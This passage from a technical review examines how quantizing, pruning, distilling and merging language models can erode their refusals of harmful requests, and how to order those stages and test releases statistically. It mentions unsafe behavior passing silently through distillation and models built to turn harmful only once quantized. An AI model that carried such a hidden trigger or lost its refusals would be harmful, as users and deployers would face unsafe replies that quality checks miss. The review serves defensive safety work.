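König and colleagues divide the student's increase over the control student by the teacher's increase over the intact teacher. For the last Qwen pair, the ratio is (60 - 6) / (92 - 4) = 0.61. The highest ratio for Llama is 0.32. The Llama students hardly changed until the teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, while the Qwen students got worse more steadily.

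With only 100 test prompts, the smaller differences are uncertain. The most severely weakened Llama teacher also wrote broken text in 19% of its replies, which could have affected its student. Students may also have learned partly from visible differences in the text, since a teacher that refuses less might include fewer warnings in its ordinary answers. König and colleagues did not compare these teachers with ones disturbed in ways unrelated to refusal, which would help show whether the loss of refusals itself passes to the student.

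The effect also appears in agents. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that filtered training data raised unsafe behavior by 34 points in one setting and by 20 points over a control in another. Results varied a lot between training runs. The student's general abilities stayed about the same, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem.

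### Aligning the teacher, the data or the student

A safe teacher is worth having, especially if the student comes from the same model family, but it doesn't guarantee a safe student. o1-mini was safer than all three of its students, but two of them became less safe by copying it. The teacher's refusals help only if the student learns when to refuse, and a set of careful answers may not teach that.

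Filtering the data removes openly harmful examples, but it did not remove R1's hesitation over jailbreak framings or whatever weakened König's students. Changing how the safe answers are written helped the reasoning models more than filtering did. A student's own answers may be the best source if it already refuses fairly well, while a student that starts from a pretrained model needs examples from elsewhere. The data for both should include harmless requests that look harmful.

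Only the student's own behavior shows all of these problems, so a developer has to test it directly, before and after distillation. A control student, distilled from a trusted teacher, helps to find the cause. If it loses the same refusals on the same prompts, the training process is probably at fault, and a new teacher won't help.

Subliminal learning could also help developers. When a developer uses distillation to recover a quantized model, the teacher is the original, unquantized model, so teacher and student have nearly the same weights. This similarity makes it more plausible that refusals carry over even when the training texts contain few harmful requests.

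## Does the order of the stages matter?

A developer who prunes, distills and quantizes a model has to choose the order of those steps and where alignment training goes among them. Researchers have mostly studied these two choices in separate experiments. The order that best preserves general ability may not be the best for teaching a model to refuse.

### Six orders of pruning, distillation and quantization

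Chhawri and colleagues tried the three steps in every possible order on Qwen2.5-3B. All six builds were the same size, about 1.6 GB. Model judges gave each build a G-Eval score for correct and relevant answers and a prompt alignment score for following the instructions in the prompt (both from 0 to 1):

| Order | Perplexity | G-Eval | Prompt alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4 | 0.830 | 0.670 |
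| Pruning → distillation → quantization | 5.0 | 0.733 | 0.300 |
| Distillation → pruning → quantization | 5.6 | 0.644 | 0.480 |
| Pruning → quantization → distillation | 5.6 | 0.610 | 0.366 |
| Distillation → quantization → pruning | 53.4 | 0.146 | 0.133 |
| Quantization → distillation → pruning | 24.1 | 0.080 | 0.000 |
| Quantization → pruning → distillation | 34.5 | 0.060 | 0.000 |

Chhawri and colleagues recommend the order with the best G-Eval score, which prunes the model before distilling it. This makes sense because distillation then also repairs damage from pruning. But they credit this order with strong instruction following, even though its prompt alignment score is less than half the original model's. Distilling first scored clearly better on prompt alignment, which is the closest of the three measures to what alignment training teaches.

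Chhawri and colleagues also warn against quantizing early. A finished 4-bit file can't be trained, so four of the six orders quantize the model, convert it back to higher precision, carry on and then quantize it again. The researchers blame the three failures on the information lost in the first rounding. However, pruning → quantization → distillation also rounds twice, and it did about as well as the orders that round once. The three orders that failed also all prune the model after quantizing it.

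Even that doesn't fully explain the collapse. Quantization alone raised perplexity only from 3.4 to 4.0, and pruning alone raised it to 5.1, so a perplexity of 24 or more from combining them is surprising. The conversion back to higher precision may have damaged the weights, a risk noted in the paper. Repeating the test with other software would show whether the order or the conversion caused the collapse.

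The experiment did not measure safety. One of its quality scores, "clarity", which combines fluency, relevance to the context and readability, also did not reflect the collapse. The build with a perplexity of 53.4 had the highest clarity score of the six.

Quantization doesn't always have to come last. *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026) distills a small image classifier after pruning and quantizing it. This works because quantization-aware training allows later stages to keep updating the weights.

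### The Progressive Intensity Hypothesis

In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose applying the gentler method first and the harsher one last, a more general rule they call the Progressive Intensity Hypothesis.

Let φ be the model, f₁ and f₂ two compression methods, and M a measure of performance on which higher is better. The advantage of applying f₁ first is

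A(f₁ → f₂) = M(f₂(f₁(φ))) - M(f₁(f₂(φ)))

If a model scores 62% when quantized first and 60% when pruned first, quantizing first has a 2-point advantage. One method is harsher than another if it lowers M more when used alone. According to the hypothesis, the advantage of applying f₁ first grows as f₂ becomes harsher relative to f₁.

Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for pruning and quantization, under several assumptions:

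- The error in one layer doesn't affect the error in another.
- Performance falls in proportion to the total squared error, so M(φ) - M(f(φ)) = β Σ‖δᵢ‖², where δᵢ is the error in layer i and β is positive.
- Pruning removes the parts that matter least.
- Rounding errors are small and average to zero.
- Each part of the model ends up either pruned or rounded, but not both. This holds when pruning removes whole layers, but not always when it removes single weights.

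Under these assumptions, order matters only if rounding changes which parts the pruning method removes. Suppose removing layer A causes an error of 1.0, removing layer B causes 1.2, and rounding either one causes 0.1. Pruning the original model removes A, and the total error after rounding B is 1.1. If rounding comes first and makes B look less important than A, pruning removes B and the total is 1.3. Finer rounding changes the pruning choice less often, so the disadvantage of quantizing first shrinks.

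This proof supports only half of the rule. A pruning method that already makes the best choice on the original model can't make a better one on a rounded copy, so quantizing first can at best match pruning first. That is a reason not to round coarsely before pruning, but the advice to quantize first when pruning is the harsher step depends on experiments.

In one test, Kim and colleagues pruned 5% of a language model, either as single weights with SparseGPT or as larger blocks with a method called SLEB. The table shows the advantage of quantizing first, in points of perplexity. A negative number means that pruning first was better:

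| Precision | Single weights | Larger blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +0.001 | 0 |
| 6 bits | -0.013 | 0 |
| 5 bits | -0.017 | -0.057 |
| 4 bits | -49.9 | -9.4 |

The order of the stages made little difference above 4 bits but a very large one at 4 bits. The 4-bit builds also rounded the activations and the key-value cache, so they were quantized much more aggressively than an ordinary 4-bit file, in which only the weights are rounded.

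The predicted trend also appeared in Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, in the older language model BERT, and in two image models. It held on tests of common sense as well as on perplexity. But when pruning was the harsher step, quantizing first often had only a marginal benefit in language models. The strongest practical lesson, which the proof supports, is to prune before any very coarse rounding.

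Some quantization methods, such as Meta's SpinQuant, rotate the weights before rounding them. Rotation helps rounding but makes it harder to tell which weights are unimportant. Removing 40% of Llama 3 8B's weights with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 8.5 without rotation and 98.2 after it, with no rounding in either case. Some of the apparent effect of quantizing first can therefore come from the rotation.

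The rule can also fail when a lot of training follows. Kim and colleagues found that full retraining may reverse the advantage, because the compressed weights then serve only as a starting point. In an extreme example from *Small LLMs* (2026), a pruned model had a perplexity above 24,000 on web text, yet after training on 50 billion tokens it performed about as well as models pruned by other methods.

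Chhawri and colleagues also trained their models between steps, but the rule of putting the more damaging step last gives no clear prediction for their experiments, because which step did more damage depends on the metric. Pruning did more damage than quantization by perplexity, but less by G-Eval, where quantization scored 0.540 and pruning 0.650.

### Can total error predict refusal?

The proof requires β to be positive, so that a larger error always means worse performance. This is reasonable for perplexity but doubtful for refusal. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning weights associated with unsafe output raised the refusal rate on one benchmark from 55.7% to 93.2%. Pruning also raised the error from zero, so β would be negative if M were the refusal rate.

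An order of stages that minimizes total error could still lose more refusals than another order. Kaya's mirrored rounding errors were the same size as the real ones but shifted refusal in the opposite direction. Von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much performance compressed models kept and how much safety they kept.

The hypothesis might work better for churn. If M is the share of prompts on which a build and its original get the same label, larger errors should usually lower M, and Kaya's 4-bit builds changed more labels than the 8-bit ones. The hypothesis could then predict how many decisions each order changes, but not whether the changes add or remove refusals. Kim and colleagues have published their code, so another team could repeat their experiments with harmful and harmless prompts with little effort.

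### Instruction tuning before or after pruning

The order of compression steps leaves open where training in behavior belongs. Xu and colleagues tested this directly in 2024. They removed half the weights of the pretrained Llama 2 7B, either before or after supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions. Four pruning methods and two patterns of deletion gave eight pairs of models. The table shows the averages over the eight pairs:

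| Measure | Tuned, not pruned | Tuned, then pruned | Pruned, then tuned | Pairs in which tuning last did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (MT-Bench, 1 to 10) | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 8 of 8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48.8% | 32.7% | 39.5% | 8 of 8 |
| Toxic replies (ToxiGen) | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.07% | 7 of 8 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 57.7% | 40.1% | 38.2% | 4 of 8 |

Tuning after pruning was clearly better for general ability than tuning before it. This is partly because the later tuning also healed the damage from pruning, while the models tuned first had no training after they were pruned. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of order. A model tuned first, pruned and then briefly healed might have done much better.

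The safety results are less clear. Toxic replies were rare in every model, at most 0.75%, so the difference on ToxiGen has little practical meaning. The largest gap on TruthfulQA came from pruning with SparseGPT and no fixed pattern, where the model scored 57.5% when tuned before pruning and 36.5% when tuned after. But scores varied widely even without pruning. The official version of the tuned model scored 32.3%, while the version Xu and colleagues trained scored 57.7%. A 21-point gap in one pair is therefore weak evidence about order.

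Bias in choices between social groups was higher overall when instruction tuning came last. Xu and colleagues suspect that the tuning itself adds this bias. In the 13-billion-parameter model, tuning without pruning raised the BBQ bias score from 7.2 to 8.4.

Xu and colleagues tuned the models on general instruction-following data and did not test how many harmful requests each model refused. Their comparison also leaves out quantization, because the quantization methods they used don't allow training afterwards.

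### Preference training before or after distillation

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order when the compression step is distillation. Their argument starts from the way reinforcement learning usually works in alignment training. The model earns a reward R(y) for a reply y but pays a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, normally the model it started as. The training maximizes the average of

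R(y) - β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability of the reply in the trained model, π_ref(y) is its probability in the reference model, and β here sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 3β and every other reply earns nothing. Training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by e³, or about 20. If the reference model refuses 10% of the time, this raises the rate to 69%, but a rate of 0.01% rises only to 0.2%. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviors, so a student may start with very few refusals and have trouble learning more. It will also seldom produce a refusal that can be rewarded during training.

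The argument is weaker for direct preference optimization. Training normally starts from the reference model, so the initial loss is ln 2 for every pair and the gradient is far from zero, however rare the preferred reply is. Cha and Cho, by contrast, write that the gradient almost vanishes when the reference model rarely gives the preferred reply.

They tested the idea first on artificial data, with mixtures of bell curves standing in for behaviors, and then on small SmolLM2 models. In one version, they aligned a 360-million-parameter model and then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter one. In the other, they distilled first and then aligned the smaller model. Aligning first gave higher rewards, with less variation between runs.

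The language experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because aligning first also meant aligning a model almost three times as large. Its reward favored text to which another small model, distilled from the same 360-million-parameter model, assigned high probability. It didn't use human preferences or refusals. That small model had learned mainly the most probable text, so the experiment hardly tests whether a student can recover a rare behavior.

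A developer can also avoid much of the problem by fine-tuning the student on written refusals before any preference training, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the student to produce a refusal first. Meta's pipeline for its pruned Llama models includes this step.

### Other training before or after compression

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied a case closer to safety. They compressed Llama 3 8B before or after unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen knowledge, in this case hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. They measured this knowledge with the WMDP questions and defined order sensitivity as the absolute difference between the scores of the two orders.

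Unlearning usually worked better when applied before compression, but the size of the effect depended on the methods combined. With an unlearning method called RMU, the order changed WMDP accuracy by 1 to 3 points for AWQ and for pruning a quarter of the weights, but by 18 points for 4-bit GPTQ. With another unlearning method, gradient difference, the order changed accuracy by 17 to 22 points for pruning.

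The same experiments included editing, which corrects individual facts in a model. Pruning before editing was generally better than pruning after it. With quantization, AWQ worked better before the edits and GPTQ after them. These effects would not have shown up on a general knowledge test. With MEMIT edits and Wanda pruning, the order changed edit success by 24 points but left the MMLU score almost unchanged. The comparison has the same complication as the six-order experiment, because a model compressed first had to be compressed again after the edits.

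*QATFactory* reports that reinforcement learning with the rounding in place gave an average accuracy 2.7 points higher on five reasoning benchmarks than full-precision training followed by ordinary quantization. The comparison does not include training a finished quantized model to imitate its full-precision original, which recovered most of the lost reasoning ability in Nvidia's experiments. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) proposes simulating the rounding from late pretraining onwards, so that all the alignment stages work on a model already adapted to it, but this has not been tested.

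Few newer tests use refusal data. In the merging experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues, preference training after the merge reduced harmful replies only slightly more than preference training before it. Dhoka and colleagues pruned models that were already aligned and varied only the healing data. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, healing with safety data reproduced the original model's refusals, but without safety data the healed model refused only 50% of unsafe prompts. Training after pruning can therefore strongly affect refusal, but the experiment doesn't show whether the alignment before pruning was still useful.

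### A fair test of where alignment belongs

A decisive experiment would put the same alignment training in different positions and hold everything else fixed. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) already uses a similar design for language models that control cars. It compares pruning after all the training, during supervised fine-tuning, during reinforcement learning, and in two parts. For refusal, the main versions could be:

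| Position of alignment | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Before | align → compress → heal |
| After | compress → heal → align |
| Split | half of the alignment → compress → heal → other half |

An experiment on stage order should start from a pretrained model, because a released chat model has already learned to refuse. The alignment data needs ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions whose right answer is "I don't know". An aligned model without compression and a compressed model without alignment would serve as controls.

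Every version needs the same amount of healing, which the experiment by Xu and colleagues lacked. The healing should train the compressed model to imitate the model as it was just before compression. Otherwise, the version aligned first might lose refusals because it healed on ordinary chat. For quantization, "compress" would mean switching on simulated rounding, and every version would end with the same rounding to 4 bits. Rath and Maliakkal suggest both simulated rounding during alignment and a short repair after quantization, and this design would test both side by side.

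When comparing alignment before and after pruning, giving both versions equal data can mean giving them unequal computing time. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so aligning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸. If pruning halves the model first, the same computing time is enough for 200 million tokens. The comparison should therefore include two runs of the version aligned last, one with equal data and one with equal computing time. A difference that appeared only in the second run would come from the smaller model needing less computation per token rather than from the order of the stages.

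The tests should measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, along with truthfulness, general ability and the share of readable replies. They also need enough prompts. If two models get different labels on a share c of n prompts, the smallest shift the comparison can reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(c/n). When c is 30%, that is about 5 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 15 with 100. Separate training runs also differ by chance, so each version needs several runs.

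If the version aligned last refused more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, with equal data and healing, that would be strong evidence for aligning after compression. If the split version did just as well, a developer could align the original model once and finish each build with a shorter alignment run. If the versions differed after a short alignment run but not after a long one, the amount of training after compression would matter more than the order.

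## Recommendations for deployment pipelines

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to choose an order based on weaker evidence. These recommendations combine direct findings with inference, and most of the findings come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Every pipeline should end by comparing the final build with the original model on the same prompts.

### Quantizing an aligned open model

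aligned original → quantization → comparison with the original → repair if the build fails

Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows. If 8 bits don't fit, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M are the best formats to try first. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as a cautious lower limit, though not as a guarantee, and rejected these builds after checking their safety results directly:

| Format | Builds rejected |
|---|---|
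| Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M | 0 of 16 |
| Q4_K_M | 1 of 6 |
| Q3_K_S | 1 of 6 |
| Q2_K | 3 of 6 |
| AWQ | 4 of 5 |
| GPTQ | 5 of 6 |

The AWQ and GPTQ figures may not apply to files made with other software, since Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B did not lose refusals.

A build that passes the test needs no safety data. Developers who use GPTQ or AWQ can still add harmful requests, paired with the original model's refusals, to the calibration data. This advice is inferred from pruning, where such data helped. Developers with more computing time can train the build to imitate the original model. Such training restored lost abilities in Nvidia's experiments, but the idea that it would restore refusals is also an inference.

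There is strong evidence for testing every build, because audits found large losses that did not show up in quality scores, and found that similar models can shift in opposite directions. The evidence for particular formats is weaker, since it covers only a few small models.

### Pruning and distilling to a smaller model

original → pruning → distillation from the original → fine-tuning with safety data → preference optimization → quantization

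Pruning should come before any low-bit quantization. Experiments support this order for preserving general ability, and we infer that it also helps preserve refusal of harmful requests. We also infer that most of the alignment training should come after pruning, mainly because a heavily pruned model needs retraining anyway.

Developers should include safety data in the training after pruning. The data should contain refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. If the original model writes the answers, developers should first remove its refusals of harmless requests. The best share of safety data seems to differ between models, so it makes sense to try several mixtures. Developers who prune individual weights with Wanda should also calibrate on refusals, which results on two Llama models directly support.

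Developers should test the model before and after quantization to learn which step caused any loss. They should also count unreadable replies. There is direct evidence that healing needs safety data, but it comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Merging fine-tuned models

aligned parents → merging, with coefficients chosen partly for safety → short preference optimization → quantization

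The developer uses the safety data first to help choose the merging coefficients and then as part of the preference training data. The evidence for training after the merge is weak, because the one direct comparison showed only a small gain in safety. If the merged model already refuses as well as its aligned parent, the developer can reasonably skip the extra training.

If harmless fine-tuning has weakened a single model's refusals, averaging its weights with those of the aligned model it started from is a repair that needs less compute. This method has the best direct evidence of any merging method, though that evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

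The test should compare the merged checkpoint with the aligned parent it would replace, in every language the deployment supports. A merge that passes with one set of coefficients may fail with a slightly different set. This is an inference from reasoning models, whose behavior changed abruptly from one blend to the next. Someone should also read a sample of long replies.

### Distilling from a stronger teacher

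student → distillation → fine-tuning on refusals and harmless lookalikes → preference optimization → quantization

Distillation can weaken refusal even when the teacher is safe or the tasks are harmless, which is a reason to train on safety data after the main distillation run. This order is an inference, because the experiments that found the weakening did not compare adding safety data at different stages.

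A student model that already refuses fairly well can generate its own safety data, but one that starts from a pretrained model needs examples from another source. Those examples should include both plain refusals and careful discussions of sensitive subjects.

If the student was already aligned, the developer should test it before and after distillation, both with and without its chat template, since the template can hide a loss of refusal. There is direct evidence that distillation can weaken refusal in students with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but little evidence for larger ones.

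### A release test for the finished build

The test gives the same prompts to the original, the build and an 8-bit copy of the original. The 8-bit copy shows how often labels change when the weights have barely changed. In Kaya's three models, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies were token-for-token identical to the original's, yet the rate of harmful replies hardly changed. If the 8-bit copy shows a large shift, the developer should check the software, the prompt format and the judge before blaming the compression.

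The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness questions, some of which can't be answered from the information given. Deployers should report a separate result for each group. They may also have to add prompts for their own users. Kadadekar's audit, for example, had no long conversations and no prompts in languages other than English.

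Tests should give every model the chat template that users will get, including easily missed details such as the current date in Llama's template and the default system prompt in Qwen2.5's. Kaya fixed the date and, for the llama.cpp builds, checked that the server had processed as many tokens as the test had sent.

One run should always choose the most probable token, and further runs should use the real sampling settings, with several replies per prompt. Prasad and Pal recommend reporting both the average attack success rate and how stable the decisions are across samples at high temperatures. If a model complies with a prompt with probability p, the variance of its label is p(1 - p), which is zero when the model always does the same thing and 0.25 when it complies half the time. When Kaya sampled each model three times, the average variance rose from 0.075 to 0.103 in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B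 build, whose decisions had become less predictable and more often harmful. In Llama the variance hardly changed (0.091 to 0.101).

### Human checks on changed labels

A person should read every pair of replies in which the judge gave the two replies different labels, without knowing which build produced which reply. Someone also needs to read a sample of the other pairs, because a judge can miss harm in both replies or flag harm where there is none.

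Kaya's check of Qwen2.5-3B shows how large that sample should be. The judge labeled the two replies differently in 101 of 562 pairs, and Kaya read all 101. He found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original's harmful in 9, a shift of (34 - 9) / 562, or 4.4 percentage points. The other 15 points of the human estimate came from 50 sampled pairs. Kaya read 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found no harm, so each one stood for almost 16 prompts and could move the estimate by 2.8 points, which is why the interval was so wide. Reading 100 of the 393 would have reduced the effect of each pair to 0.7 points.

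The length limit should also be high enough for replies to finish. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies that hit the limit, compared with 12.9% of those that ended before it.

### Testing whether a shift is real

Suppose 54 of 400 prompts change from compliance to refusal and 13 change the other way, as in Kaya's test of Llama on jailbreaks. Compliance has shifted by

(13 - 54) / 400 = -10.25 percentage points

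McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 333 prompts on which the two builds agree, since they carry no information about the direction of change. If quantization had no net effect, each of the other 67 prompts would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would then occur about once in 2 million tests (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷). With a and b for the two counts, a quick approximation is

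(a - b)² / (a + b) = 41² / 67 = 25.1

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level.

The 95% interval for the shift is -14.1 to -6.4 points, or about 3.9 points on either side of the estimate. Without the same prompts for both models, it would be wider, at about 6.7 points on either side with a separate set of 400 prompts for each.

The number of prompts needed depends on the churn c and on the smallest shift d that the test should detect:

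n = (1.96√c + 0.84√(c - d²))² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real shift of size d four times out of five. With 15% churn and a 5-point shift, n is about 470. Other combinations give:

| Churn | 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 80 |
| 15% | 1,310 | 470 | 120 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 630 | 150 |

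These numbers apply to each group of prompts separately. XSTest's 250 safe prompts, for example, are too few to reliably detect a 5-point rise in over-refusal at any of these churn levels.

### Why 100 prompts are too few

With 100 prompts and 15% churn, about 15 labels change. A true 5-point shift would typically split them 10 to 5, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 30% of the time. Significance requires a split of at least 12 to 3, so the test would detect the shift only about one time in five.

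Kaya first tested Qwen's real rounding error, added at full precision, on 150 prompts, which were too few to show whether its effect differed from that of the actual 4-bit build. The shift was 0.7 points with the added error and 4.7 with the 4-bit build, but the interval for the difference ran from -9.3 to +1.3. On all 562 prompts, the added error produced a shift of 4.8 points.

A nonsignificant result also doesn't show that a build is safe, since a very small test would almost never detect a shift. A better rule is to set a limit in advance, such as 5 points in either direction, and approve the build only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies within it. With 470 prompts and 15% churn, the interval extends about 2.9 points on either side, so a build passes if its measured shift is no more than about 2 points. An unchanged build would pass about three times in four, or almost nine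 times in ten with 600 prompts. With 100 prompts, the interval extends 6.4 points on either side, so even a build with a measured shift of zero would fail.

When a pipeline tests many builds, the p-values need correcting, because some differences will look significant by chance. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kaya's 8-bit llama.cpp build of Llama complied 2.8 points less often than its original, with p = 0.027. That was the smallest of four p-values, so the corrected value is 4 × 0.027 = 0.11, which is no longer significant.

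### What to do when a build fails

The developer has several options, with very different costs:

| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another format of similar size | A conversion and a new test | No known measurement predicts which format will pass |
| More bits | For Llama 3.1 8B, about 8 GiB at 8.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.6 GiB for Q4_K_M | May not fit on the device |
| Repair with Q-resafe | About 1.2 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, plus prompts and an aligned model to answer them | Can copy the original's over-refusal |
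| Training to imitate the original | 0.3 to 6 billion tokens in Nvidia's experiments | Effect on refusal not tested |
| External filter | Memory and computing time for a second model | Works only where the deployer controls the software |

Using more bits is the best first choice if memory allows. If it doesn't, switching to another format takes the least effort. Anyone who tries many formats should save some unused prompts to test the final candidate. A build whose true shift is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing, so among ten such builds, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Repeating the test on new prompts catches most of these chance passes.

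An external filter is a classifier that reads requests, replies or both and blocks the harmful ones. On a phone or laptop, it could use up much of the memory that quantization saved. It also misses some harmful replies and blocks some harmless ones, and when harmful requests are rare, the wrongly blocked replies can outnumber the harmful ones it catches. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the build complies with 20 of them. A filter that catches 16 of those 20 replies but also blocks 2% of harmless replies would block about 2,000 harmless replies. A filter therefore suits a hosted service with a serious misuse problem better than a small local assistant. If a filter is used, the release test should include it.

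### Builds made by someone else

An attacker can design a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so deployers should test untrusted weights in the form they will serve.

For an ordinary third-party build, it is best to make each party responsible for what it can check. The original developer can publish a set of test prompts with its own model's labels. The publisher of a build can state which original, software version and calibration data it used, and report how the build's results compare with the original's. The deployer has to make the final check, because only it knows the real chat template, sampling settings and users.

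None of this requires a large laboratory. Kaya built, ran and judged all the versions in that study in about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory. Kaya published the labels and prompt identifiers but withheld the replies, which shows that people can share safety results without spreading harmful text.

Moonshot already has a program for checking companies that host its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strange benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. Many of these came from wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an earlier version of the program, which focused on tool calls. The current version has six tests. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes the first,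 which sends incorrect sampling settings to check that the host rejects them. The others cover images, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test uses very long answers, which can expose damage from quantization that shorter tests miss.

A full run of the six tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, and Moonshot plans a public leaderboard of hosts. None of the tests measures refusal, so a host could pass them all with a build that had lost the ability to refuse. Adding a refusal test would probably increase the running time only slightly, because most refusals are short, while the mathematics test alone averages 32 attempts at each problem, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer.

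### EU rules on modified models

In the European Union, legal responsibility depends on who changes the model. The AI Act places duties on the "provider", usually the organization that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) mentions distillation, quantization and merging in its guidelines on these duties. When the provider makes such changes, the result counts as the same model, so the provider's duties also cover its own quantized builds.

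Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, training an original with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³. Pruning that model to 4 billion parameters and training it on 94 billion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, or 1% of the threshold. Ordinary post-training quantization involves no training, so it would also fall below the threshold.

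The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how many refusals it loses, since the largest losses in Kadadekar's audit came from builds that needed no further training. The Commission calls the compute threshold indicative, so it could perhaps treat a change that used little compute as significant if it greatly increased systemic risk, but the guidelines give no such example. The guidelines are also not legally binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

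*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, concludes that responsibility for smaller modifications seems to stay with the original provider, even if it didn't make them, unless the modified model goes on the market under the modifier's own name or trademark. In practice, this can leave the original provider responsible for a build it never sees.

A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models, including risk assessment. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the number used to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the example. The estimate for a merged model includes the compute that trained the weights being combined, while the estimate for a distilled model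 can leave out the compute that trained the teacher.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has a safety chapter for providers of models with systemic risk. None of its ten commitments mentions quantization, pruning, merging or distillation by name, but several could apply to them. Providers must describe the versions they release, including differences in risks and safeguards. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines their case that its risks are acceptable, they must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

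Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

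The Code of Practice also reduces some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk. A quantized build will often meet the benchmark condition because it is slightly less capable. To meet the condition on safeguards, a provider would need evidence that the build still refuses, which the release test can supply.
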